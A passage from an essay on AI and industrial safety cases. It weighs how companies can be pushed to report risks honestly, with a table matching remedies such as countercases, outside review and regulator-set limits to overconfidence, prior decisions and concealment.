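A company could also stop attaching automatic penalties to its own risk reports, as Anthropic did after the pressure that Karnofsky described. The economic model of cheap talk suggests why this might work. When the company's bias falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the number of messages a regulator can believe rises from two to five. But without automatic penalties, a company could report a serious risk and carry on as before.

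One compromise would be to have different people answer the two questions that Kaas and Habli distinguish. One group would estimate the risk, and another would decide in advance what should happen at each level of risk. For example, a high estimate could require the board to publish a decision and its reasons within 30 days, rather than automatically stop work. The estimators would then have less reason to distort their answer, provided their pay and careers didn't depend on it.

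### Matching the remedy to the cause

The Nimrod inquiry suggested three reasons a confident claim can rest on unfinished work: overconfidence, a decision already made, and concealment. The remedies differ in which of these problems they address. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has compared the remedies in practice.

| Remedy | Overconfidence | Decision already made | Concealment |
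|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Case | Helps if front-line staff can correct it | Little effect | Helps a little, because more people read it |
| Countercase | Helps most | Helps only if a fault can still delay the project | Helps if the team can see the files |
| Backup claim | Helps, because the author has to imagine being wrong | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limit set by a regulator | Helps if the author has to show that the system meets it | Helps if the regulator can refuse | May replace vagueness with lies |
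| Outside review with access | Helps if it examines substance | Helps only if it comes early enough | Helps most |
| Legal protection for estimates | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if fear of lawsuits is the reason |
| No automatic penalty | Little effect | Removes one reason to steer the verdict | Helps a little, because an admission costs less |

A regulator could strengthen any of these remedies by requiring authors to name, in advance, a finding that would make them withdraw the claim. The oil company could write in one sentence that it would withdraw its claim if the valve took more than ten seconds to close in any test. The company could try to evade the requirement by naming something absurd, such as the loss of the whole platform, but readers could notice this without access to its files.
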